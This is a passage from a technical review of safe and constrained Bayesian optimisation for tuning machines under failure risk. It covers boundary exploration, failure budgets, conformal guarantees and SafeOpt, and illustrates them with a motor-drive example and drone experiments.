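Hickman and colleagues conclude that the right strategy depends on how much of the space is infeasible, and they advise estimating this share from past experiments before the campaign starts. They call a cut-off of 0.8 effective for heavily constrained problems such as the perovskites, but in their own results on the perovskites, a cut-off of 0.5 needed fewer trials and had fewer failures.

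### Why the best setting is often next to a failure

*Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints* (Tian, Zuniga and colleagues, 2024) argues that the best setting usually lies on the boundary between feasible and infeasible settings. Engineers tend to discover physical limits by pushing for better performance. To make an aircraft wing lighter, a designer removes material until the wing starts to break, so the best design is the last one before that point. To make a motor move a stage faster, an engineer raises the voltage until the motor overheats.

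Tian and colleagues examined nine engineering design problems, including a welded beam, a pressure vessel and a speed reducer. In every problem, between one and three constraints were exactly at their limits at the best known solution. However, these are textbook problems, and most minimise weight or cost subject to limits on strength or size. A designer can almost always save weight by giving up strength, so the optimum can be expected to lie at a limit, whereas a controller's gain has no such built-in trade-off.

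The argument fails if performance peaks before the machine reaches its limit. If the drive's current limit were 90 A, gains 1 to 9 would be feasible and the best would be gain 8, one step inside the boundary. Tian and colleagues accept that this can happen, especially when the limit is set by the user rather than by physics. The jumping robot fits their argument better, since its best jump used 93% of the estimated current limit.

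### Searching along the boundary

Their method, BE-CBO, predicts success with several neural networks, usually five, trained on the same data from different random starting points. The average of their predictions is the success chance C, and their disagreement, measured by the standard deviation σ, shows how uncertain it is. The search maximises expected improvement among settings where

C ≥ 0.5 − σ.

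Suppose the networks give candidate A success chances of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.55. The average is 0.3 and σ is 0.23, so the cut-off is 0.27 and the search may try A. If later trials narrow the predictions to between 0.25 and 0.35, the average may still be 0.3, but the cut-off rises to about 0.46 and excludes A. The method therefore risks a likely failure only where the trial would give information about the boundary.

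Tian and colleagues also tested the product and a fixed cut-off of 0.5, keeping the rest of the method the same. The product did clearly worse, for two reasons. It can favour settings that are almost certain to succeed but offer little improvement. The search can also get stuck deep in the infeasible region if the cost model greatly overestimates the improvement there. For example, an expected improvement of 100 with a success chance of 0.05 gives a score of 5, well above the 1.8 for B. The trial fails, but the classifier had already given it a 95% chance of failing, so the success chance may fall only to 0.04 and the search proposes a similar setting again.

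In the Anubis benchmark, the product ranked about as well as a cut-off of 0.5. That benchmark had only two parameters, capped the success chance and used a different base score, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. The fixed cut-off kept up with BE-CBO on problems with few parameters, but fell behind on those with many parameters and few feasible settings because it explored too slowly.

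The full comparison covered three artificial functions and the nine design problems, with ten runs of 200 trials each. BE-CBO was at or near the top throughout. On one artificial function, it found the best setting in a far corner, while the product and a rival method both got stuck at two mediocre peaks in the middle. BE-CBO stayed competitive when the team moved the optima of the three artificial functions into the interior. The comparison counted each failure only as a wasted trial. Tian and colleagues say this leaves out other consequences, including broken material and damaged motors.

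Wang and Li explain why a search using the product tends to stay near past successes when failed trials return no cost. Expected improvement changes only after a success, and the success chance is highest where trials have already succeeded. They keep the product but raise the success chance of settings that may be on the boundary, multiplying it by 1 + ρ, up to a maximum of 1. Here ρ is the model's probability that the constrained quantity is within 1.96 standard deviations of its limit. This raises A's success chance from 0.3 to 0.58 and B's from 0.9 to 1. The scores become 2.3 for A and 2 for B, so the search now chooses A.

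With the same constraint model, this change improved the median best result on all eight test problems. The failure rate rose on four problems and fell on the other four. For example, it rose from 18% to 30% in a simulated lunar landing and fell from 33% to 23% in a simulated swimming task.

### What a margin costs

If the best setting lies on the boundary, a safety margin rules it out. If the engineer keeps the motor drive 10% below its limit, at no more than 63 A, the highest gain allowed is 6, which raises the cost from 2 to 5. The size of this increase depends on how quickly the cost changes near the boundary. If gains 6 and 7 had almost the same cost, the margin would make almost no difference.

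A high cut-off on the success chance also acts as a margin. If trials have succeeded up to gain 5 and one has failed at gain 8, a cut-off of 0.8 with the straight-line classifier excludes gains 6 and 7. No trial at a lower gain changes their success chances, so the search never gets past gain 5. If the engineer can set the gain in steps of 0.01, the search tries 5.60, 6.08, 6.46 and 6.76 and reaches 7.00 on the fifth trial, whereas the product reached gain 7 in two trials.

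A smooth penalty can have a similar effect. The review of constrained methods describes *barrier* methods, which avoid the sudden jump of a fixed penalty by increasing the penalty as a setting approaches the limit. But a standard barrier grows without bound at the limit, so it rules out gain 7 no matter how little weight the barrier has.

Margins also reduce coverage, and the loss grows with the number of parameters. Suppose each parameter has one limit and the engineer excludes the 10% of its feasible range nearest that limit. This leaves 81% of the feasible settings to search with two parameters, but only 35% with ten.

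A margin may still be right for the finished machine. At gain 7 the drive's peak current averages exactly 70 A, so if it varies slightly from run to run, the cutout will trip about half the time. The engineer may then prefer gain 6 for daily use. A trial at gain 7 would still show how much performance the engineer gives up by using gain 6.

### When feasible settings are rare

With dozens of parameters and constraints, a search may spend most of its trials looking for a single feasible setting. One response is to choose each trial from a small part of the space, called a *trust region*. SCBO, an established method of this kind, centres a box on the best setting so far. It enlarges the box after a series of improvements and shrinks it after a series of trials without improvement.

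Ascia, Raponi and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Driven Trust Region Bayesian Optimization*, use the models' predictions to place the box. Their method, FuRBO, scatters many points in a ball around the best setting so far and ranks them by prediction, without running trials at them. Points predicted to be feasible come first, ordered by predicted performance, and the rest follow, ordered by predicted violation of the constraints. The smallest box that contains the top 10% becomes the trust region. If those points lie to one side of the best setting, the box moves there, even if no trial has yet succeeded in that direction.

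The tests used artificial functions, with 30 trials per parameter. With 10 parameters and 54 constraints, FuRBO found feasible settings on all nine functions, while SCBO found none on three. With 40 parameters and 39 constraints, FuRBO succeeded on eight functions and SCBO on none. With 69 constraints, FuRBO succeeded on one, and with 189, on none. In a separate test on three functions with 10 parameters, FuRBO's final regret ranged from about a third to less than a hundredth of the expected-improvement product's.

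These results apply to few physical machines so far. The tests with 40 parameters allowed 1,200 trials, far more than most hardware campaigns can run. FuRBO also requires a measurement of how badly each failed trial violated each constraint, which a tripped cutout does not provide. Because it uses a single box, it may provide little information about feasible regions elsewhere.

*Trust Region Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Penalized Constraint Handling* (2026) combines a trust region with a penalty for violating constraints. *Bayesian Optimisation under State-Preservation Constraints* (2026) approximates the feasible region as a geometric shape instead of predicting feasibility point by point. It replaces the constraints with linear approximations near the current setting and uses the resulting region to propose trials.

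### Crashes when a person judges the trials

Some machines have no measurable cost. A pilot may know a good drone flip on sight but be unable to write a formula for it. *Preferential Bayesian optimisation* asks the person which of two trials was better and fits a hidden quality score to the answers. If the scores are f(A) and f(B), and each judgement has noise σ, the probability that the person prefers A is

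Φ((f(A) − f(B)) / (√2 σ)).

CrashPBO, the method in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*, records each crashed trial as worse than every successful one, so five successes and two crashes produce ten extra comparisons. In the motor drive, gain 8 would then rank below even gain 1, which would probably lower the estimate for gain 7 too, as floor padding does. But comparisons show only which setting is better, not by how much.

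In simulations where about half the space was infeasible, crash feedback cut crashes per trial from 0.30 to 0.11 when the person compared each new trial with the best one so far. When each comparison involved two new trials, the reduction was smaller, from 0.18 to 0.12. The final settings were slightly better in both cases, but the improvement was smaller than the spread between tests.

The team then tuned a pendulum that had to swing itself upright. In 20 trials per method, 4 swing-ups failed with crash feedback, 8 without it and 9 with random search. With an extra weight on the pendulum, the counts were 6, 8 and 12. Each method had only one campaign per setup, so these differences could partly be due to chance.

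A crash in this method can be any result the user rejects outright. While tuning a small self-balancing robot to drive over a ramp, the user reported three crashes because the robot turned too slowly. The preferred steering settings were near the middle of their ranges, so the best setting in this task was away from the boundary.

In a third experiment, three people each tuned a drone's backflip over 15 trials and had two or three crashes. One settled on a small flip, one on a round flip and one on a fast flip. The median trial took 75 seconds if the drone crashed and 25 seconds if it did not. At those durations, a trial of candidate A would take 60 seconds on average and a trial of B 30 seconds. B's expected improvement, which is 1.5 times A's per trial, would then be three times A's per minute.

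## Allowing a limited number of failures

When a drone is learning a backflip, the search can tolerate many crashes if each one only delays it by a minute or two, but a crash that might also wreck the only drone puts all the remaining trials at risk. Forbidding failures reduces that risk but keeps the search close to settings already believed to be safe. A *failure budget*, the same idea as the safety budget introduced earlier, is a compromise that allows a limited number of failures.

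### How long the machine lasts

Suppose a share q of trials fail, and each failure destroys the rig with probability d. Each trial then ends the campaign with probability qd, so the campaign lasts 1/(qd) trials on average. With d = 0.1, a bold search that fails in 30% of its trials gets about 33 trials on average, while a cautious one that fails in 5% gets 200. In both cases, the rig survives until its tenth failure on average. Individual campaigns vary widely. Half of the bold ones end by trial 23, and about a quarter end within the first ten.

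The longer campaign does not always give better coverage. Suppose 200 settings are feasible, but only 40 are in the region the cautious search is allowed to enter. Both searches have time for 100 trials, and neither repeats a setting that worked. The table shows the average number of feasible settings each search has tried successfully by the end.

| Chance that a failure destroys the rig | Bold search | Cautious search |
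|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 (11% coverage) | 36 (18%) |
| 0.01 | 61 (30%) | 40 (20%) |
| 0 | 70 (35%) | 40 (20%) |

The cautious search covers more than the bold search if one failure in ten destroys the rig, even though it never enters most of the feasible space. The bold search covers more if only one failure in a hundred does, and the two cover the same amount at about one in 22. Spare rigs also favour the bold search. With a single spare, the two cover about the same amount even at one in ten.

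Engineers can change d as well as q. A crash mat that halves the chance of serious damage doubles the expected length of the campaign without ruling out any settings. The formula simplifies by treating q and d as constant. A search that learns from its failures will fail less often later, and a setting far beyond the limit may do more damage than one just past it.

How many failures to allow depends on how serious each one is. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021) note in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* that the number can be fairly large if a failure is only a crashed simulation.

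### Spending a failure budget

Most constrained search methods do not consider how many failures they have left. Marco, von Rohr and colleagues (2020), in *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures*, proposed XsF, which does. It first estimates how low the cost could go. It then scores each setting by multiplying the likelihood that the cost there equals that level by the predicted steepness of the cost there. Settings with high scores are likely to be close to a minimum.

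A separate rule controls risk through a required chance of success, ρ. The program converts ρ to a position z on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 99% becomes 2.33 and 1% becomes −2.33. After each trial, it adds

(2.33 − z) × F/B + (−2.33 − z) × B/(2T)

to z, where F is 1 if the trial failed and 0 if it succeeded, B is the number of failures left and T is the number of trials left. The first term makes the search more cautious after a failure, especially when few failures remain. The second makes it gradually bolder, especially when it has many failures left for the remaining trials. The table shows how a required chance of 10% would change in four cases.

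| Last trial | Failures left | Trials left | New required chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 10 | 99 | 9% |
| Failed | 9 | 99 | 18% |
| Failed | 2 | 50 | 69% |
| Failed | 1 | 50 | 99% |

When the required chance of success is above 50%, the search considers only settings that meet it. At 50% or below, it multiplies each setting's score by its chance of success, which allows jumps to distant regions. It also uses this weighting until it finds its first feasible setting, so it does not need a safe starting point.

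Once the allowed number of failures has occurred, the search requires each remaining trial to have at least a 99% chance of success. If the model's probabilities are right and each of 50 remaining trials has exactly a 99% chance of success, there is still a 39% chance of at least one more failure. If that failure would destroy the last rig, the engineer should end the campaign instead. The method also needs a measurement of the constraint after each failure, which a tripped cutout may not provide.

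The main tests used two artificial functions, with 100 trials and 10 permitted failures per run. The unsafe settings formed many separate areas. Marco and colleagues compared XsF with two methods that ignore the failure limit, and stopped those methods when they reached it. The table gives averages over 50 runs.

| Method | Regret, 6 parameters | Safe trials per 100 allowed | Regret, 10 parameters | Safe trials per 100 allowed |
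|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained expected improvement | 0.33 | 68 | 0.75 | 15 |
| Constrained entropy search | 0.14 | 61 | 0.74 | 16 |
| XsF | 0.09 | 90 | 0.70 | 28 |

XsF ran more safe trials with both 6 and 10 parameters. It also had lower regret with 6, but with 10, none of the methods came close to the best setting.

The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the budget rule. XsF also scores settings differently, and that alone can make a large difference. On the same 6-parameter function without constraints, the new score had a regret of 0.02, while the best of four established scores had 0.34. A fairer test would use the same score with and without the budget rule.

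XsF also did best in two smaller tests. One tuned the compression of a neural network, with 20 trials and 5 permitted failures. The other tuned four gains of a simulated cart that balances a pole, with 100 trials and 15 permitted failures. None of the tests used a physical machine.

A tight limit on failures could end a search before it finds the best settings. *Bayesian Optimization Parameter Tuning Framework for a Lyapunov Based Path Following Controller* (2025) describes 32 trials on a real vehicle, in which the search recorded a penalised cost for each unstable run. Unstable behaviour was frequent in trials 17 to 24, while the model was still learning which gains were stable, and the best result came at trial 31. If four of those eight trials were failures, each with a 10% chance of wrecking the vehicle, the search would have had a 34% chance of ending before it reached its best setting.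 A limit of three failures would certainly have ended it before then.

### Holding the failure rate at a chosen level

XsF relies on the model's probabilities, which may be wrong. In *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) instead adjust the search according to how often it has failed. Online conformal prediction corrects a model's stated uncertainty by checking its past predictions against the results.

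Their method, SAFE-BOCP, predicts each setting's margin to the limit, which is negative if the setting is unsafe. A setting qualifies for a trial if the predicted margin minus β standard deviations is at least zero. The engineer also supplies one or more settings already known to be safe, and these always qualify.

The program sets β from a running tally. After each trial, it adds

η × (F − a)

to the tally, where F is again 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, η is a step size, and a is slightly below the permitted failure rate. With 100 trials, a permitted rate of 10%, a step size of 2 and a starting tally of 0, the formula in the paper gives a = 0.086. Each failure then adds 1.83 to the tally, and each success subtracts 0.17.

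If the first trial fails, the tally rises to 1.83. β is infinite whenever the tally is 1 or more, so only the known safe settings qualify. After five trials at those settings, the tally is 0.97 and β is about 2.2. After six more successes, the tally is below zero and β is 0, so a setting qualifies even if its probability of being safe is only 50% under the model.

This rule limits the total number of failures. The search cannot fail while the tally is 1 or more, so the tally always stays below 1 + 1.83 = 2.83. The number of failures in 100 trials equals the final tally divided by 2, plus 100 × a, which is less than

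2.83/2 + 8.59 = 10.

The limit holds for any constraint function, however badly the Gaussian process fits it. But it requires that the starting settings are safe, that the engineer fixes the number of trials in advance, and that every trial correctly shows whether the constraint held. If a bearing wears and the starting settings become unsafe, the limit is no longer guaranteed.

A second version allows for noisy constraint readings, provided the noise is independent from trial to trial and normally distributed with a known standard deviation. It counts a trial as a failure unless the reading is well above zero. For 100 trials, requiring a reading at least 3.1 standard deviations above zero keeps the true failure rate within the chosen limit with a probability of at least 90%.

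Neither version makes any particular trial safe. A long run of successes lets the search take more risks later. After 50 successes in a row, the tally in the example would be −8.6, and the search could fail six times in a row before it had to return to the starting settings. If each failure had a 0.1 probability of destroying the rig, a campaign with nine failures, the most the bound allows in this example, would have a 61% chance of losing it. Trials at the starting settings also take time without adding coverage.

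Zhang and colleagues compared SAFE-BOCP with SafeOpt, which is designed to avoid all violations. In a test with one parameter and 25 trials, SafeOpt reached about 85% of the best possible value when its assumptions were right. SAFE-BOCP reached 84.5% with a permitted failure rate of 10%, so allowing failures brought no benefit in this case. When the kernel was wrong, SafeOpt violated the constraint, while SAFE-BOCP stayed within the permitted failure rate and reached about 87.5%. SAFE-BOCP also stayed within its permitted failure rates in tests with film ratings and a simulated chemical reactor.

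Some methods control only the long-run average and set no strict limit for a short campaign. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) describes a way to choose among controllers while keeping average discomfort within a budget. In a test with three budgets, the average exceeded the budget at first, while the method was learning how much discomfort each controller caused. It settled at the budget after about 600 rounds for the loosest budget, 1,500 for a tighter one and longer for the tightest, so a hardware campaign of 50 trials would end long before the average settled. After 20,000 rounds, all three averages were within 2% of their budgets.

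### Evolutionary search with machines that cannot be replaced

Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of settings, make new ones by changing or combining the best, and discard the worst. Allmendinger and Knowles (2011), in *Evolutionary Search in Lethal Environments*, consider a population in which each member is a physical device. Their example is a set of robotic capsules that will eventually examine patients from the inside. The algorithm sends new control software to each capsule. If the software destroys a capsule, the population permanently shrinks by one.

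If every failure destroys a capsule, 30 capsules provide 30/q trials in total, or 100 at q = 0.3 and 600 at q = 0.05. Each loss also slows the search, because fewer capsules can run at the same time.

The simulations used artificial problems with 50 yes-or-no choices. About three quarters of randomly chosen designs were lethal, but the populations started with 30 good ones. On the most difficult landscapes, where small changes could turn a good design into a lethal one, a fairly standard algorithm lost its whole population after about 25 of the 200 planned generations. The search did best with less randomness, when it kept the best designs, chose parents more strictly, changed exactly one choice at a time and rarely or never combined designs.

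These algorithms could not predict whether a new design was lethal. *Violation avoidance*, a method from 2009, predicts that a candidate is unsafe, and rejects it, if the nearest setting tried so far was unsafe. If the motor drive has succeeded at gain 5 and failed at gain 8, this rule allows gain 6 but rejects gain 7, which is closer to 8. If gain 6 then succeeds, gain 7 is equally close to a success and a failure, so the result depends on how the program breaks ties.

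In their 2021 survey of 18 safe learning and optimisation algorithms, Kim and colleagues found only two evolutionary studies, one on violation avoidance and one by Allmendinger and Knowles. They also listed open questions, including how to estimate an unknown safety limit and what to do if the limit changes over time. In their 2022 benchmark, they wrote that they knew of no further evolutionary work since 2011, no accepted guidelines for comparing methods, and no earlier comparison of evolutionary and Gaussian-process methods.

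That comparison used two artificial functions with two parameters, and each run had 100 trials. One function had four separate peaks. When failures were unlimited and the runs started near two of the lower peaks, violation avoidance could find the highest peak even if unsafe settings surrounded it. When a single failure ended the run, violation avoidance did very poorly because it usually failed early, and two variants of Gaussian-process methods did best. When all the starting settings were around one isolated peak, no method found a better one, even with unlimited failures. The benchmark allowed either unlimited failures or none, so it does not show which methods work best when five or ten are allowed.

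Uchida, Hamano and colleagues (2024), in *CMA-ES for Safe Optimization*, added a safety rule to CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that draws new settings from a normal distribution and gradually moves and reshapes it. The modified algorithm estimates how fast the constrained quantity can change between settings. In the motor drive, gain 5 draws 50 A, 20 A below the limit. If the current rises by at most 10 A per unit of gain, gains up to 7 are safe. If the algorithm overestimates the rise at 20 A per unit, it allows only gains up to 6. It moves any proposal outside the allowed range to the edge of that range. After a failure, it increases its estimate of the rise, which makes the range smaller.

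In tests with a simple limit on one parameter, the median number of unsafe trials was zero on every function. Avoiding unsafe trials slowed the search, which needed almost twice as many trials on one 20-parameter function. In other tests with 20 parameters, the method ran some unsafe trials early, probably because it had too little data to estimate the rate of change. All the functions were artificial and free of noise, and the longest runs allowed 200,000 trials, far more than any robot could perform.

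## Expanding outward from settings known to be safe

If one failure would destroy the only machine, the search can try only settings that can be shown to be safe beforehand. It therefore starts from settings the engineer already trusts and expands outward. Each result may allow it to go a little further.

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, which works in this way. The original version maximises one quantity and requires that same quantity to stay above a threshold. In the motor drive, the search minimises the cost while a different quantity, the current, must stay below a limit. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended SafeOpt to such cases by predicting each constraint separately and counting a setting as safe only if it meets them all.

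### How SafeOpt chooses a trial

SafeOpt uses Gaussian processes to predict a range for the current and a range for the cost at each gain. Each range extends a chosen number of standard deviations on either side of the predicted mean. After every trial, SafeOpt keeps only the overlap between each old range and the new one, so the ranges never widen and the safe set never shrinks.

To certify new settings, SafeOpt also needs a *Lipschitz constant* L, which here is the most that the current can change per unit of gain. A gain x′ joins the safe set if the set already contains a gain x for which

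u(x) + L × |x′ − x| ≤ 70 A,

where u(x) is the upper end of the range for the current at x.

Suppose the engineer trusts that gain 3 is safe and knows that the current rises by at most 10 A per unit of gain. Without measurement noise, a trial at gain 3 returns exactly 30 A. Gain 7 can then draw at most 30 + 10 × 4 = 70 A, but gain 8 might draw 80 A. From this single trial, the engineer can certify all seven feasible gains and none of the infeasible ones.

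The cost at the other six is still largely unknown. SafeOpt chooses the next trial from two groups of safe settings. *Expanders* are settings that might enlarge the safe set. SafeOpt tests whether a gain is an expander by assuming that its current is at the lower end of its range and checking whether the rule would then certify any new gains. *Potential optima* are settings that might have the lowest cost, because the lower end of their cost range is no higher than the lowest upper end of any safe setting's cost range.

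The table shows invented ranges for four of the seven gains after the trial at gain 3. The cost range at gain 5 has the lowest upper end, 25.

| Gain | Range for current | Could it certify gain 8? | Range for cost | Could it be the best? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5–17 A | No (5 + 70 = 75) | 35–55 | No |
| 3 | 30 A | No (30 + 50 = 80) | 26 | No |
| 5 | 44–56 A | No (44 + 30 = 74) | 5–25 | Yes |
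| 7 | 50–70 A | Yes (50 + 10 = 60) | 0–36 | Yes |

SafeOpt tries whichever setting in the two groups has the widest range, here gain 7. It skips gain 1, which is as uncertain as gain 5, because a trial there could neither enlarge the safe set nor find the lowest cost. The trial at gain 7 returns a cost of 2 and a current of 70 A. That current is at the top of its range, so gain 8 stays outside the safe set.

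Suppose that trying another gain could not show that gain 8 is safe, and that only gain 6, with a cost range of 1 to 9, might still have a cost below 2. SafeOpt tries gain 6 and measures a cost of 5, so it has no useful trials left. It has found the best feasible gain in three trials without a failure. The safe set contains all seven feasible gains, but coverage by trial is only three out of seven.

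With separate constraints, SafeOpt compares the width of a range in amperes with that of a range in units of cost, so its choice depends on the units. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest rescaling each quantity by its expected variation.

### What the guarantee covers

Sui and colleagues proved a guarantee for the original version, which maximises a quantity f that must stay above a threshold. The proof assumes that the list of settings is finite, that the starting settings really are safe, and that f changes no faster than L allows between any two settings. It also assumes that the norm of f, which measures how rough f is by the standards of the chosen kernel, is below a known bound. The measurement noise must have a known limit and average zero regardless of earlier trials, and the ranges must be wide enough according to a formula in the paper.

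Under these assumptions, two statements hold together with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where the engineer chooses δ. The first is that every trial in the campaign is safe. The second is that, after a finite number of trials,

f(x̂) ≥ f\*(ε) − ε.

Here x̂ is the safe setting whose range has the highest lower end, ε is an accuracy the engineer chooses, and f\*(ε) is the highest value of f among the *reachable* settings. A setting is reachable if the search could certify it by repeatedly applying the rule from the starting settings, with f known only to within ε at each step. Berkenkamp and colleagues proved the same two statements for several separate constraints.

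The guarantee therefore concerns the best reachable setting, which may be worse than the best feasible one. Suppose that, because of noise, the search knows the current only to within 1 A. From gain 3, the rule then gives at most 30 + 1 + 10 × 3 = 61 A at gain 6, but 71 A at gain 7, which is above the limit. A trial at gain 6 does not lower the bound for gain 7, because 60 + 1 + 10 is also 71. The best reachable gain is therefore 6, with a cost of 5 instead of 2. If the engineer can set the gain in steps of 0.01, the search can reach 6.9, where the cost is 2.21. The guarantee also excludes safe settings beyond an unsafe gap.

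The formula for the ranges is extremely cautious. It sets the half-width, in standard deviations, to the square root of

2B + 300 γ log³(t/δ),

where B limits the square of the norm, t is the number of the trial, and γ is the most information that t measurements could provide about f. With B = 1, γ = 5 and δ = 0.05, the ranges at trial 100 extend about 810 standard deviations either side of the mean. The bound on the number of trials is just as extreme. If seven settings are reachable, and both the noise and the required accuracy are a tenth of the typical size of f, the second statement is certain to apply only after more than 200 billion trials. This is a worst-case bound, so it says little about how many trials a real campaign needs.

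Berkenkamp and colleagues used a later formula, which gives a half-width of about 2.2 standard deviations for the same numbers. In their drone tests, they set the half-width to 2. They note that a constant width roughly limits the chance of failure in each trial, not over the whole campaign. If each of 30 trials were at a setting that barely qualified as safe, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one violation would be about 50%, though most trials are further inside the limit.

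### Certifying settings without a Lipschitz constant

Engineers rarely know the Lipschitz constant of a real machine, so in practice Berkenkamp and colleagues use a simpler rule, which Sui and colleagues had mentioned as an option. A setting joins the safe set if its own range lies entirely within the limit.

For the motor drive, suppose the model starts with an expected current of 50 A at every gain, with a standard deviation of 30 A. The kernel is the same as in the earlier examples, with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours, and the ranges extend two standard deviations either side of the expected current. After a trial at gain 3, the upper end of the range is 58 A at gains 2 and 4, so both join the safe set. At gains 1 and 5 it is 82 A. Gain 1 stays out for now because the kernel does not account for lower gains drawing less current. The table shows what happens if the search then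 moves up one gain at a time.

| Gains tried | Next gain | Upper end of its range | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 58 A | Yes |
| 3 and 4 | 5 | 65 A | Yes |
| 3 to 5 | 6 | 66 A | Yes |
| 3 to 6 | 7 | 76 A | No |

The search needs four trials to reach gain 6 and cannot certify gain 7, which draws exactly 70 A. With a Lipschitz constant of 10 A, one trial certified everything up to gain 7. The results differ because the constant encodes the engineer's knowledge of the drive exactly, while the kernel encodes it only vaguely.

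Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that the simpler rule keeps the safety guarantee if the assumptions about the kernel and noise hold. They did not prove that the search eventually explores everything it could safely reach. Finding the expanders takes more computation. For each candidate, the program adds an imaginary measurement at the favourable end of its range, updates the model and checks whether any new setting qualifies as safe. To save time, it checks the most uncertain candidates first and stops at the first expander.

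### Mapping the safe region or finding one good setting

A simpler search would apply an ordinary acquisition function within the safe set, for example by always choosing the setting with the highest optimistic estimate. Sui and colleagues compared this search with SafeOpt on 100 random functions of two parameters, each with 100 different starting points. After 100 trials, SafeOpt had a lower average regret. Both searches rarely broke the safety limit. The simpler one sometimes got stuck because it did not try unpromising settings at the edge of the safe set, where trials would have shown that better settings were also safe.

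Later methods divide the effort between expansion and optimisation differently. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, proposed StageOpt, which expands the safe set first and optimises afterwards. In the first stage, it tries the most uncertain expander each time. Once the expanders' remaining uncertainty is too small to matter, it switches to an ordinary search within the safe set. The two stages can use different measurements. In a medical trial, for example, the first stage could use only the patient's reports of comfort.

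In simulations with 100 trials per run, StageOpt enlarged the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good settings sooner. The first stage ended when the safe set had not grown for ten trials, or after 80 trials at most. A campaign of 30 trials might leave few trials for the second stage and spend many expanding into a region with no good settings.

*Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Schreiter and colleagues, 2015) presents an active learning method for machines such as combustion engines and gas turbines. The method tries the safe setting the model is most uncertain about, and the paper proves an upper bound on the probability of failure. On the motor drive, such a search would eventually try gain 1, which SafeOpt skips. Berkenkamp and colleagues consider this inefficient for optimisation because it means learning the whole function. Learning the whole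 function is useful, however, if the best gain may change later.

High uncertainty at a setting does not necessarily mean that a trial there would reveal much about other settings. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, choose trials by how much they are likely to reveal about whether other settings are safe. If the model gives a setting a probability p of being unsafe, the uncertainty about its safety is its *entropy*,

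H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The entropy H is zero when the model is certain either way and highest, at 0.69, when p is 0.5. Suppose gain 8 has a 30% chance of being unsafe, so H is 0.61. A trial at gain 7 might lower that chance to 5% or raise it to 55%, with equal probability. The entropy would then be 0.20 or 0.69, which averages 0.44, so the trial would reduce entropy by 0.17 on average. The method calculates this expected reduction for every pair of a safe setting and another setting, and runs the trial with the largest one.

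The calculation accounts for measurement noise. If the ammeter is unreliable at gain 7 but accurate at gain 6, a trial at gain 6 may give more information about gain 8, even if the current at gain 7 is more uncertain. The method also doesn't need a Lipschitz constant or a grid of settings.

On its own, this rule maps the safe region. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) added a second score for how much a trial would reveal about the best value within the safe set. The search runs the trial with the highest score of either type. Both scores measure information, so the comparison does not depend on the units of current or cost. Bottero and colleagues proved that, with high probability, this search eventually learns the best safely reachable value to any chosen accuracy.

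Turchetta and colleagues (2019) argue in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* that learning whether every setting is safe wastes trials if the aim is to find one good setting. In their framework, an ordinary search suggests a setting without considering safety. If that setting has not yet been certified as safe, the framework runs safe trials to learn whether it can be. It therefore expands the safe set only toward settings that the search suggests.

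| Method | Purpose of the next trial | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Schreiter and colleagues | Reduce the largest uncertainty in the safe set | Modelling the machine at all safe settings |
| Bottero and colleagues, 2022 | Learn whether other settings are safe | Finding the limits of the safe region |
| StageOpt | Expand first, then optimise | Both aims, in a long campaign |
| SafeOpt and Bottero and colleagues, 2024 | Expand or optimise, as the model suggests | One good setting, after a wide search |
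| Turchetta and colleagues | Check settings that another search suggests | One good setting, in few trials |

The last column follows from how the methods choose their trials, and there is less evidence from practice. *Safe Bayesian Optimization in Process System Engineering* (2025) examines SafeOpt and three other methods, and reports that their effectiveness in that field is not well understood.

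### Drones

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) reports the first test of SafeOpt on a real robot, a small commercial drone with four rotors. In each five-second trial, the drone had to move one metre sideways. The search adjusted two controller gains, with 10,000 possible combinations, some of which were certain to cause a crash. It started from a stable but sluggish controller and used the rule without a Lipschitz constant.

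None of the 30 trials fell below the performance threshold, and the final controller moved the drone quickly and smoothly. The first three trials were near the starting gains, and later ones spread over the whole safe set. The team pointed out that ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have begun with the most uncertain combination, which makes the drone unstable, but they did not run that search for comparison.

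The threshold was meant to exclude controllers much worse than the starting one. But the printed formula requires a cost at least 5% below the starting controller's, which would exclude the starting controller itself. The sign or the percentage is probably a misprint.

In the 2016 study, the team tuned a more complex controller on the same type of drone, again with two parameters. At first, the only safety constraint was a limit on the tracking error. The search moved towards increasingly aggressive settings, which tracked the target well but amplified measurement noise. Good tracking did not guarantee safe flight, so the drone crashed, and the team ended the experiment after this first serious crash.

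They then added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on how fast the drone could rotate. With both constraints, the search stopped expanding before it reached the dangerous settings, and every setting it tried was safe. It also found a better combination of settings within the limit, in which stronger damping allowed a slightly faster response.

In a further test, the drone flew in a circle with a radius of one metre. The team included flight speed in the model, so results at one speed could help certify settings at a slightly higher one. Starting from 1 metre per second, the search safely reached 1.8. At higher speeds, the drone could not follow the circle closely enough. The best settings at 1.8 metres per second were less aggressive than those at 1, so a search at a single speed would not have found both.

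### Spinal cord stimulation

StageOpt's main practical test involved a patient with severe paralysis. A device with 32 electrode channels stimulated the patient's spinal cord to improve grip, and StageOpt chose the pattern of active electrodes. It learned from comparisons between patterns rather than from numerical scores. Over ten weeks and 564 trials, it tried no unsafe pattern.

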